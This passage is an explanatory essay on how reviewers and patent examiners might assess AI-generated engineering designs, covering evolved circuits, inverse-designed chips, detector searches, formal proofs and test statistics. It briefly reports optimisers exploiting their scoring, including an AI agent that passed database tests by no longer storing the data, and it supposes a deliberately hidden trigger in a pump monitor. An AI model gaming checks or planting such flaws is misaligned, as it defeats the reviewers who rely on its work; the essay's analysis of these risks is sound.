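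The program was a genetic algorithm. It started with 50 random versions of the 1,800 bits that configure the corner, loaded each version onto the chip and played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones. A version scored well if its output voltage differed between the two tones. The program then produced 50 new versions, mostly by combining and randomly altering the better ones, and repeated the process. After about 4,100 rounds the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. All 5,000 rounds took two to three weeks.

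To find which cells mattered, Thompson next held the outputs of as many as possible constant without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit's behaviour. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

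A patent can leave out what skilled people already know. Electronics engineers know that they can delete a gate whose output goes nowhere, but deleting such gates from Thompson's circuit would break it. A wiring diagram fully describes a circuit only if the parts affect each other solely through the wires. Human designers make sure of this because they could not otherwise predict what a circuit will do. Thompson's program was scored only on the circuit's output, so nothing required it to do the same.

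Even an exact copy might not work. The 1,800 bits would fit on a page, but when Thompson loaded the best version into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Thompson did not try a second chip in this experiment, but warned that the circuit might depend on peculiarities of the chip it evolved on. An inventor who disclosed only the bits would therefore struggle to defend a claim that covered the circuit on every chip of that model.

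A specification that included all 50 final versions, the scoring formula and the test equipment might pass the *Wands* test, at least if the same procedure worked on other chips. Another of the 50 versions scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new corner, and 100 more rounds restored perfect performance. At five seconds a test, 100 rounds of 50 tests take about seven hours and can run unattended. That is far less work than courts have accepted in other cases.

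But each reader would get a slightly different circuit. That is fine for a patent, but a safety reviewer would have to test a new design every time. Depositing the original chip would not help either, because a depository cannot grow copies of a chip as it can of a bacterium.

The circuit handled new frequencies better than new temperatures. It gave a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kilohertz, although the program had tested only two frequencies. The chip had stayed within five degrees of 31 °C during the experiment, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. The output was sometimes wrong when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and also when he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

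This did not surprise Thompson, because without a clock the circuit could measure time only by the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. That is only a small part of a mechanistic account, but a reviewer who read it would know to test the circuit at high and low temperatures.

Thompson planned to run the next experiments on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a version would score well only if it worked on all of them. Suppliers of AI-generated designs could do the same. A program that has to work across the whole operating range is less likely to rely on conditions peculiar to one test bench.

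### Microwave chips that people could copy but not read

In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a *Nature Communications* paper on a method for designing microwave chips. Engineers usually design the metal structures on such chips by choosing a familiar layout and adjusting its dimensions. The team instead used inverse design. *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design* defines this as a process in which the user specifies the desired output and the machine finds the geometry.

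According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, the method had three main steps:

1. The researchers represented a small patch of chip as a black-and-white image of between 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 pixels. The largest grid allows 2⁶²⁵ layouts, or about 1 followed by 188 zeros.
2. They trained neural networks to predict from such an image how the structure would scatter and radiate electromagnetic waves.
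3. A program generated 4,000 random layouts, used a network to predict their behaviour and selected those closest to the target. It randomly modified these to make another 4,000, and repeated the process.

The networks made this practical because they are much faster than a full simulation. The method designed a chip 300 micrometres square in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional means.

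The team manufactured some of the designs and found that they performed much as the networks had predicted. One was a broadband amplifier for millimetre waves, the very short radio waves that some 5G networks use (James, 2025, *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design*). Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, said of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (The Engineer, *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*).

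These chips are much easier to reproduce than Thompson's circuit. A manufacturer needs the image, the dimensions and the details of an industry-standard process. One likely reason is that the program judged its layouts by predictions, so it could not exploit the quirks of an individual chip. It could still have exploited errors in the predictions, so the measurements on manufactured chips matter. A Princeton thesis, *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), provides a fully open-source version of the general approach for similar structures, so other people can try it too.

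This would probably satisfy patent law's disclosure rules, since inventors do not have to know why their inventions work. An inventor could claim the layouts disclosed in the specification. A claim to every layout with the same bandwidth would be much riskier after *Amgen*, because readers would have to search for the undisclosed layouts themselves.

Sengupta's remark is becoming less true. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to make a filter that passes frequencies up to 7 gigahertz and blocks higher ones. They then moved a tiny optical probe over it to map its electric field at four frequencies.

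At frequencies the filter passes, the map showed a continuous path from input to output, surrounded by a one-pixel gap with more metal beyond it. Near the cutoff, standing waves appeared and the energy stayed closer to the input, a pattern somewhat like that of a conventional coupled-line filter. The researchers think the unconnected metal helps by slowing the wave, but they did not test this by removing it.

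Sengupta also returned to the problem in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026). They write that how such structures work "has received little study," and that engineers have no established way to diagnose one that fails. They gave 22 layouts, as text, to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 without a calculator or simulator. The model had to translate each layout into an ordinary circuit diagram and predict its behaviour.

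It traced the connections correctly in all 22, except that it missed one isolated square of metal. Its numerical predictions were less reliable. For eight layouts from a genetic algorithm, its average error was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.76 for guessing the same standard value every time. It tended to predict features at frequencies about 16% too low, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 gigahertz.

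Zhou and Sengupta then used the model to repair seven designs that had missed their targets. It could change at most twelve squares and receive up to five simulations of its changes. It improved all seven designs, and five met their targets. In one case it identified a large piece of metal connected only to ground, and changed two squares to connect it to the signal path instead. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

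That is good evidence that the model had understood something about this layout, because a merely plausible explanation would be unlikely to predict the result so closely. The evidence for the seven repairs together is weaker, because the researchers ran each repair only once and nobody checked how many designs random changes would have fixed under the same limits. The model's predictions of loss were almost exact at 40 gigahertz but came to only about three-quarters of the simulated loss at 80 gigahertz, so a reviewer should rely on its explanations only at the lower frequency.

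None of these tests used the chips from 2024, so they show that people can partly explain such designs, but not that anyone has explained those chips. Newer designs may be harder to read. According to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), the Princeton work used a single layer of metal, while a program at the University of Southern California uses several. With several layers, an engineer would also have to work out how they affect each other.

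### Detectors that physicists learned to understand

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time from violent events such as collisions between black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light down two 4-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program called Urania to search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. *Physical Review X* published the work in April 2025.

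Deciding where to put each mirror is hard because there are so many separate arrangements to try. The physicists instead adjusted continuous settings on a grid in which every cell contained a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so changing the settings can turn the grid into LIGO or into a design nobody has drawn before. A 3 by 3 grid has up to 187 settings, and a 5 by 5 grid has 463.

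Urania ran 1,000 optimisations at a time, each adjusting the settings of one candidate to make it more sensitive. It chose better candidates more often and added a little random noise so that the search would not get stuck. Meanwhile, other processes removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor.

Urania scored each candidate at 100 frequencies. When the physicists used fewer, it sometimes produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies being scored. Those designs would have passed every test but been nearly useless at the frequencies in between. A reviewer should therefore test an AI-generated design at some points that the program didn't use for scoring.

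Krenn and colleagues published 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a proposed successor to the present detector, even after they tuned Voyager for the same frequencies. (The 2023 version of the paper gives a total of 50, but its breakdown by type adds up to 59.) The largest improvements in sensitivity ranged from 2.2 to 5.3 times, depending on the target. For the aftermath of neutron star collisions, the average improvement was about 4.1 times. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 (4.1³) times as much space, so it might observe about 69 times as many of these events.

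All these figures come from simulations, and the headline comparisons leave out thermal noise, the random jitter of the mirrors' coatings. The physicists calculated this noise for their simplified designs and found it "unacceptably high" in those with very short light paths. They searched again with a minimum path of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. The design for general use would still need better coatings for its full benefit at low frequencies.

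The designs were also hard to understand, and one reportedly took months to work out. The physicists removed mirrors and empty spaces one at a time and left them out if the sensitivity barely changed. They then replaced complicated groups of parts with simpler ones that did the same job, and compared what remained with known techniques. They explained three designs in detail this way.

Most of the designs they examined feed the two arms from the sides with separate lasers, whereas LIGO splits one laser's light between them. The design for general use also sends the outgoing light through an extra 3-kilometre cavity, where it bounces back and forth before reaching the detector. This reduces quantum noise in much the same way as a scheme that human physicists proposed in 2001.

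The design for detecting supernovae has an extra ring in which light circulates after leaving the arms. The ring contains a 17-metre cavity whose mirrors weigh only 10 grams, so the pressure of the light can move them. According to the explanation, the moving mirrors act like a spring and amplify the signal. The physicists checked this by simulating the same detector with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. In this comparison, light pressure made the signal about a thousand times stronger but increased the noise only slightly.

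To understand the neutron star design, the physicists spent time simplifying it and accepted half the sensitivity of the original. Their explanation applies to the simplified detector, so a supplier who explained that version but built the original would have explained the wrong design. A reviewer with 40 hours could not do months of simplification, so the supplier should simplify the design before submitting the file and test the simplified version as a new design.

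Later work has concentrated on finding more designs. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes a neural network that can largely replace the slow simulator. This should reduce the computation that searches need, but searches could then produce unexplained designs faster than physicists can study them. Krenn told The Debrief, according to Hanks, that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done." Most of that task remains, since there are 50 designs and only three detailed explanations.

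### Where an examiner and a safety reviewer would agree

The last two rows of the table are estimates of what an examiner and a reviewer would probably decide. For the detectors, the reviewer would decide whether to let an observatory build one and rely on it.

| | Thompson's circuit | Princeton microwave chips | Urania detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a skilled person reproduce it? | Not reliably from the 1,800 bits alone | Yes, from the layout and the manufacturing process | Yes in simulation, but nobody appears to have built one |
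| What range does the disclosure cover? | One corner of one chip, at 26 to 36 °C | The manufactured layouts, under the conditions measured | The target frequencies, in simulation |
| Does anyone know why it works? | Only in part | Not at publication; later work partly explains similar layouts | Yes, for three simplified designs |
| Patent examiner | Refuse a claim to all chips of that model | Allow claims to the disclosed layouts | Allow claims to the explained designs if the simulations are credible |
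| Safety reviewer | Allow only the original chip, in the tested conditions | Allow where a failure would be harmless or easy to stop | Allow a prototype, but not reliance on it |

The patent examiner and the safety reviewer would both refuse to accept Thompson's 1,800 bits as a design for any chip of the same model, because the evidence covers only one chip. Both would accept that other people can reproduce the Princeton layouts, but would reject extending the results to every layout with similar performance. In these cases, patent law leads to the conclusions a safety reviewer should reach, for nearly the same reasons.

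A reviewer and a patent examiner would disagree about Thompson's original chip. The reviewer could reasonably let a laboratory use it at 31 °C, since that chip had worked at that temperature, even if no one else could make another. The examiner could not grant a useful patent on that basis, because the public would learn only how to make a circuit that might not work.

The reviewer's answer for the Princeton amplifier would depend on its use, though the examiner's would not. In a phone, a fault might drop a call, and ordinary tests would be enough. If the oxygen pump's monitor used the same amplifier to radio its alarm to the nurses, the reviewer would want a mechanistic account or a second alarm that did not depend on the amplifier.

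Patent law and an observatory's requirements differ most over the detectors. American patent law does not require anyone to have built an invention, so a good simulation and a clear explanation might be enough for a patent, but an observatory would need a prototype first. Krenn and colleagues randomly changed all the settings of their three explained designs by amounts on the order of 0.1% or less, then readjusted the lasers to compensate. The detectors still lost some sensitivity. They did not consider the loss unreasonable, but the only way to find out whether a manufacturer could keep the errors that small is to make real mirrors.

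## Proofs, simulations and tests in place of an explanation

An expert can sometimes check a design without knowing why it works. Under the draft rule for AI-generated designs, a supplier may therefore offer other evidence, such as a formal proof, if it has no explanation of how the design works. That evidence is good enough only if someone can state exactly what the design must do and check that it does.

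### A result that was hard to find and easy to check

The clearest recent example comes from mathematics. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

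The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches the space around each point. If it is never zero, nearby points always end up in different places. According to the conjecture, the whole map can then be reversed, so distant points also end up in different places.

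The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into three new ones:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao lists three points that the counterexample maps to (−1/4, 0, 0): (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). For the second point, the formula for the last coordinate gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as it should. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check the other eight values in a few minutes. Calculating the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere, takes longer but is routine.

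Finding the map was much harder. For a map like this one, the determinant could contain up to 1,299 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. Tao compares this with the 120 coefficients in one general formula of this kind. Even three formulas have only 360 numbers to adjust, so trying combinations at random would almost certainly fail.

People accepted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture before they had a good explanation of it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen note in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI system gave no explanation, and they account for only some features of the formulas. Tao gives a fuller account, based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. If a cubic has three different linear factors, any of them could have been the linear polynomial, which is why three points map to the same point. One step in Tao's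 account still lacks a fully satisfying geometric explanation, but this does not make the counterexample less certain.

Most engineering designs are harder to check than this counterexample, partly because they can't be fully written down. The three formulas are the whole counterexample, but a drawing of a pump bracket leaves out the flaws in the metal and the weather on the roof. Alpöge also needed only one case in which a general rule failed, while the bracket's supplier claims that the bracket will hold in every permitted condition, which one success does not prove. Finally, mathematicians had agreed for decades on what would disprove the conjecture, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a bracket could hurt someone.

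### Proofs about software

Software is more like the counterexample, because the text of a program determines most of what it does. Formal verification proves that a program has a certain property for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Someone first writes a specification that states the property exactly. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that derives the property from the program in small steps. A program called a checker confirms that each step follows one of a short list of permitted rules.

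A proof checker can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that such a checker makes proof-writing an ideal job for language models. It does not matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether they crash.

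According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the small programs that run these tests. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could not cover them all.

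The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip, Linux and a fixed amount of memory, running one thread at a time. They do not rule out other kinds of bug, or crashes in parts of a library that the test programs never use. Where Claude found and patched bugs, a user who still has the old version gets no guarantee.

The usual comparison is with seL4, the core of an operating system and one of the first large programs that people formally verified. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic and Theorem took a few weeks. The difference in effort is enormous, even though the comparison is a little unfair to seL4, whose proof showed that the program does what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash.

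The new proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each test program. They are almost completely illegible to people, and nobody will read them or needs to, because they are excellent evidence as long as the specification is right.

### Proving the wrong thing

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) use a program that is supposed to find the largest number in a list to show how a specification can go wrong. The first row of the table is their example, and the other two rows extend it.

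| Property proved | A program that has this property | Its answer for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is at least 0 | Always answer 0 | 0 |
| The answer is at least as large as every number in the list | Find the largest number and add 1 | 8 |
| The answer is at least as large as every number in the list, and is in the list | Find the largest number | 7 |

A checker would correctly accept a proof for each of the three programs. Even the last property has a gap. No answer can satisfy it if the list is empty, so someone still has to decide what the program should do in that case.

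A verifier can accept many programs without checking that their answers are correct. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method for producing verified programs. On one set of simple coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition that the answer had to meet, so the verifier confirmed little more than that those programs were well formed and would finish running. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately written specification.

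Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system in which every proof had to refer to the specification. About 11% of its verified programs on one set of problems, and 15% on another, still failed tests that the system had no access to. The most likely reason is that the specifications did not fully capture what the problems required.

Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the program. A person therefore has to be able to read the specification for an AI-generated design, even if nobody reads the proof.

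For the crack monitor on the hospital's oxygen pump, a proof that the software never crashes would be useful, because a crashed monitor cannot sound an alarm. But the same proof could hold for a monitor whose alarm never sounds. Proving that the monitor detects every crack would require an exact definition of how a cracked bracket vibrates, and engineers who had that definition would have little need to train a model.

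Faults can also lie in whatever the proof assumes. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a file compression program that had been proved correct with the proof system Lean. The test found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

### A wind turbine foundation checked by simulation

No proof can cover the steel and seawater involved in a physical design, but simulations can show how the design should behave if the known equations and the data are right. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used simulations to guide an AI system as it designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A language model turned written requirements into settings for engineering software, ran the software, read the results and tried again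 when something failed.

1. An optimisation program shaped the foundation by removing steel where the load was light and adding it where the load was heavy. A program called CalculiX calculated the stresses.
2. The system scaled the result up for a 20-megawatt turbine. A second optimisation program then adjusted the dimensions, using a simulator called Zwind to predict how the turbine and foundation would respond to wind and waves.
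3. An automated reviewer scored the design out of 100 for capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. The researchers had calibrated it on 11 existing projects. The search could end only when the total reached 85 and no individual score was below 60.

They compared the result with TuQiang, a foundation that more than 200 people had spent two years developing for a turbine of the same size. The AI system's design needed 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt instead of 278, which is 8.1% less and saves 450 tonnes over the whole foundation. Its estimated cost per kilowatt was also 8.1% lower. In the simulations, the stresses, fatigue damage and mooring forces stayed within their limits, and the foundation's natural frequency was safely away from the frequencies at which the turbine would shake it.

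"Certifiable" has a limited meaning here. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, gave the design Approval in Principle. This means the concept meets the relevant rules and can go on to detailed design, but it does not permit anyone to build or operate the foundation. People still have to do the detailed design, inspect the manufacturing and obtain final approval. Yu and colleagues add that breaking waves and similar effects ultimately need wave basin tests or extremely expensive simulations, and that only a full-scale prototype could show whether the foundation survives typhoons.

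The society's experts relied on the simulations but also asked three rounds of questions, starting with the overall reasons for the design, and the team refined the design in response. The foundation was of a familiar type, based on a published reference model, so the experts had a good idea of what to ask. This case better supports using simulation alongside an explanation than in place of one.

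Yu and colleagues overstate the result when they call the approval proof that their automated reviewer predicts human experts' decisions. They submitted only their highest-scoring design. Even if only 5% of designs with such a score could win approval, a single submission would succeed one time in twenty. Nobody knows whether the society would have rejected a low-scoring design. Steel use and cost also make up 55% of the score, so a high score partly reflects a low-cost foundation.

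### Errors that a simulation repeats

Running the same simulation again will not reveal a mistake in the simulator. Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026), in *KAYROS*, describe an example from delivery-route planning software they built with AI assistance. The program issues certificates that a route plan is the best possible. In one set of problems, travel times jumped at certain moments, and the program replaced each jump with a steep slope. The slopes interacted badly with the program's rounding tolerances, and the team had to retract and repair invalid certificates. They warn that reproducible arithmetic "can reproduce the same defect on every machine."

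For the pump bracket, a reviewer could look for this kind of mistake by using different simulation software or, preferably, by tapping the bracket and measuring whether its natural frequency matches the simulated one.

A program that searches for the best score may exploit such errors, or anything the score leaves out, as Urania did when the physicists scored its detectors at too few frequencies. Chip designers often judge a layout by an estimate of its total wire length, which is quick to calculate. According to *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this estimate ignores congestion between the wires and whether signals arrive on time. A program that minimised only wire length could therefore produce a layout that scored well but did not work.

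Sometimes a requirement is so obvious that nobody writes it down. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions an AI agent that made a database six times faster, and still passed the tests, by no longer storing the data.

### Several layers of checks

Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, call verification "the limiting step" in using AI to design chemical plants, because AI agents can propose changes faster than anyone can check them. Demeyer runs a company that sells software for this work, but pointing out a bottleneck in checking is not especially convenient for such a company.

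The checks are divided into layers. Syntactic checks confirm that the files have the right format. Semantic checks compare the files with each other, for example checking that a valve in one drawing also appears in the instrument list and the 3D layout. Physical checks include whether the mass and energy going into the plant match what comes out. Safety checks cover pressure relief, hazardous areas and the distances between equipment.

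A similar set of checks for the oxygen pump would confirm that the bracket's file is complete, that its bolt holes line up with those on the pump, that the stresses are within limits, and that the oxygen keeps flowing if the bracket breaks. A computer can run the first two checks in a moment, and they catch many careless mistakes. But a bracket can pass both and still crack, so a long list of passed checks is reassuring only if some of them cover problems that could hurt a patient.

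Some qualities are hard to turn into rules. Schweidtmann and Demeyer say that experienced engineers can recognise a neat, maintainable pipe layout at a glance but would struggle to define one. AI reviewers can help only by providing evidence for a human to consider. Schweidtmann and Demeyer also warn against copying software companies' habits too closely. A company can often undo a faulty software release within minutes, but a plant owner may already have paid for a pressure vessel made to the wrong specification.

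Chip design has some of the best automatic checks in engineering. Programs can prove that two versions of a circuit behave identically, confirm that signals arrive on time and check that a factory can manufacture the layout. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, still expect review and validation to become the bottleneck. They cite a 2019 study of software developers, who spent about 44% of their time on coding, testing and similar tasks. If AI made those tasks ten times faster, the whole job would be only about 1.66 times faster (1 / (0.56 + 0.044)).

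Lee and colleagues also think that the usual human review fails when a correct AI-generated circuit follows no pattern that an engineer recognises. The microwave chips from Princeton followed no such pattern. Lee and colleagues recommend more thorough checks for new kinds of failure, as well as explanations. One reason may be that chip companies rely heavily on knowledge that engineers carry in their heads. An AI system can break an unwritten rule, and an automatic check will not catch the error because the rule is missing from the check too.

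### How many tests are enough

Physical tests avoid the simulator's errors because they use the real object. Their main weakness is that it takes a great many tests to show that a failure is rare.

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failing, and that one trial does not affect another. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials to make such a clean run unlikely if the rate really were that high:

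(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials instead of 2,995 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Testers must also count every trial. A supplier who tests batches of 299 brackets until one batch has no failures, and reports only that batch, has not shown anything about the failure rate.

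A useful trial for the hospital would be a bracket holding a pump for ten years. If the hospital wanted fewer than 1 bracket in 1,000 to fail in that time, the supplier would have to test 2,995 brackets for the full ten years without a failure. Testing ten times as many for one year would not be equivalent, because metal fatigue builds up, making a bracket more likely to crack in its tenth year than in its first.

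Engineers usually speed up such tests by shaking the part harder than it would shake in service, so a day on the rig might represent a year on the wall. But this works only if the harder shaking causes the same kind of damage faster, and to know that, somebody has to understand how the bracket fails. Without an explanation of how it fails, the supplier may have no way to run a convincing test in a reasonable time.

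The trials also have to resemble real use. If a combination of cold and vibration occurs on one day in 1,000 and always breaks the bracket, a test lasting 299 typical days has a 74% chance of missing it (0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.74). In a heated laboratory, the combination will never occur, however many brackets the supplier tests.

### Starting with a few

Staged use means first letting people use a design in a few places where a failure would do little harm, then extending permission as the record of its performance grows. The hospital could hang its first pumps from the new bracket with a steel cable as a backup, and inspect them every month. This provides evidence from real conditions, including ones nobody thought to test.

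It works best for products that sell in large numbers. Three thousand garden pumps could provide good evidence within a year or two. If only a dozen hospital pumps use the bracket, they will accumulate 240 pump-years in two decades. By the rule of three, even with no failures, that would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 80 a year, even ignoring the effects of age, and by then the pumps would be due for scrapping.

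Staged use also exposes the first users to a risk that others avoid, so for the hospital, the backup cable matters more than the number of pumps.

### What each substitute can miss

The substitutes differ in what they miss, so a combination is often stronger than more of the same kind of evidence.

| Substitute | Unstated requirements | Errors in the model | Rare conditions | Deliberately hidden flaws |
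|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Misses them | Misses differences between the model and the real machine | Covers all those in the model | Rules out any that would break the proved property |
| Simulation | Misses most of them | Misses the simulator's own errors | Covers those that somebody simulates | Misses those that no simulated case triggers |
| Physical tests | Can reveal some by accident | Can reveal those that affect the tests | Usually miss them | Usually miss them |
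| Staged use | Can reveal many | Can reveal many | Reveals them when they occur | Reveals them when something triggers them, perhaps in every copy at once |

Deliberately hidden flaws are a special problem because the rule of three assumes that nobody has arranged for the tests to go well. Suppose someone designs the pump monitor to stay silent whenever a recording begins with a secret 32-bit code. There are about 4.3 billion such codes, so a reviewer would have to play about 13 billion recordings with random codes to have a 95% chance of hitting the right one. A proof that the alarm always sounds when the measured frequency drops by a tenth would rule out this flaw for cracks that cause such a drop.

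An explanation can also help if the reviewer checks that it accounts for every part of the design. A section of code with no stated purpose is a good reason to ask questions. The reviewer has to do this check independently, because a supplier who planted a flaw won't mention it. The check is less useful for a trained model, where a hidden flaw may be spread across thousands of weights that also do something legitimate.

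### When to accept a substitute

A proof can replace an explanation when the property it proves is all that people need from that part of the design. If the oxygen pump's software must never open two particular valves at once, an engineer can state that requirement in one line. A checked proof that the software meets it is better than any explanation of how it does so. Someone other than the supplier should approve the specification and the model of the machine. The supplier should also test the real valves, since one could stick open even if the software is perfect.

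The draft rule already lets tests replace an explanation when they cover the full range of use and users can stop a failure in time. Staged use can provide some of those tests if enough copies are in service.

Simulation alone should not replace an explanation where a failure could cause serious harm. If the simulator has a good record with similar designs, a reviewer may need only a short explanation of what is new. For an unfamiliar design, the reviewer needs the explanation in order to tell which of the simulator's assumptions matter and which measurements would test them.

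The hospital's pump bracket needs an explanation as well as simulations and tests. The suppliers cannot test thousands of brackets for ten years, and no specification covers everything that might happen to a pump on a wall. But a reviewer who knows that the bracket shakes most when vibrated near its natural frequency can estimate that frequency with a simulation and concentrate the few affordable vibration tests around it.

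## Who checks, when, and who may see the disclosure

A good file on the pump bracket protects patients only if someone has the time to read it and the authority to stop the bracket from being installed. Patent law has examiners read the disclosure and leaves much of the remaining checking to competitors, who can challenge a patent after the patent office grants it.

### How patent offices enforce disclosure

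American examiners have about 20 hours on average for each application, and searching for earlier inventions can take half of that. These figures come from GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The time allowed depends on the technology and the examiner's seniority. An examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for a satellite communication system.

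Nearly 50 examiners took part in GAO's focus groups. They said the office cares more about how many applications they finish than about how well they examine them, and that bonuses reward speed and volume but not quality. Some applicants exploit this by rewriting their claims after the first decision, when the examiner has much less time left. One examiner described getting four hours for an entirely new set of claims.

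According to Stanford Law School, examiners who are short of time often prioritise novelty and obviousness over disclosure. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time for each application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. This is stronger evidence than the examiners' own complaints, although a promotion can change more than the time allowed for each application.

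According to the patent office's figures for 2023, 84% of patents met all four main legal requirements, so about one in six failed at least one. GAO criticised how supervisors check examiners' work, partly because supervisors can choose which decisions to look at.

Other people can challenge a patent after the office grants it. Article 99 of the European Patent Office's *European Patent Convention* allows any person to oppose a patent within nine months, and the same office's *Oppositions* lists insufficient disclosure among the permitted grounds. The U.S. Code's *Post-grant review* sets the same time limit for American post-grant review, which also allows challenges based on disclosure. The challenger must show that the patent is more likely than not invalid.

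After nine months a challenge becomes much harder. The U.S. Code also provides for inter partes review, but only on novelty and obviousness. Someone who thinks a patent teaches too little generally has to go to court, where the U.S. Supreme Court's *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership* (2011) requires "clear and convincing" evidence. Patent Court's *Written description and enablement*, an online litigation reference, confirms that this higher standard applies to disclosure. A challenger whose evidence made it 60% likely that a specification was inadequate should win if they filed in the ninth month but would probably lose if they sued in the tenth.

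### Proof before use

A patent owner may need some certainty about the patent to raise money or build a factory, which is a reasonable argument for making old patents hard to overturn. But that need for certainty is a bad reason to keep using an AI-generated design that may be faulty, such as a bracket on a hospital wall.

Suppose that using a sound bracket brings the hospital a benefit B, that using an unsafe one causes a harm H, and that p is the chance that this bracket is unsafe. Using it is worthwhile on average only if

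(1 − p)B > pH, so p < B / (B + H)

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, p must be below 1%. Under a presumption like the one in patent law, the bracket could stay in service at p = 60%, because nobody could prove clearly enough that it was unsafe. Nobody will know B and H exactly, but when a failure would do far more harm than a success would do good, the supplier should have to prove that the design is safe, rather than the hospital having to prove that it is unsafe.

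The decision also has to come before the first use. By the end of a nine-month challenge period, the bracket might already have been holding up oxygen pumps for nine months. There should be no deadline for raising a problem after that, since a crack from metal fatigue might take ten years to appear.

A regulator also cannot rely on complaints to trigger a review, the way patent law largely does. The patient beside the pump has probably never thought about the bracket, so somebody has to review every hazardous design.

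The European practice of letting anyone object is still worth copying, but objections should come earlier, as in India, where any person can object before a patent is granted. A regulator could similarly announce that a supplier had applied for permission, then wait a few weeks before deciding. That would give an engineer who had seen a similar rib crack time to say so.

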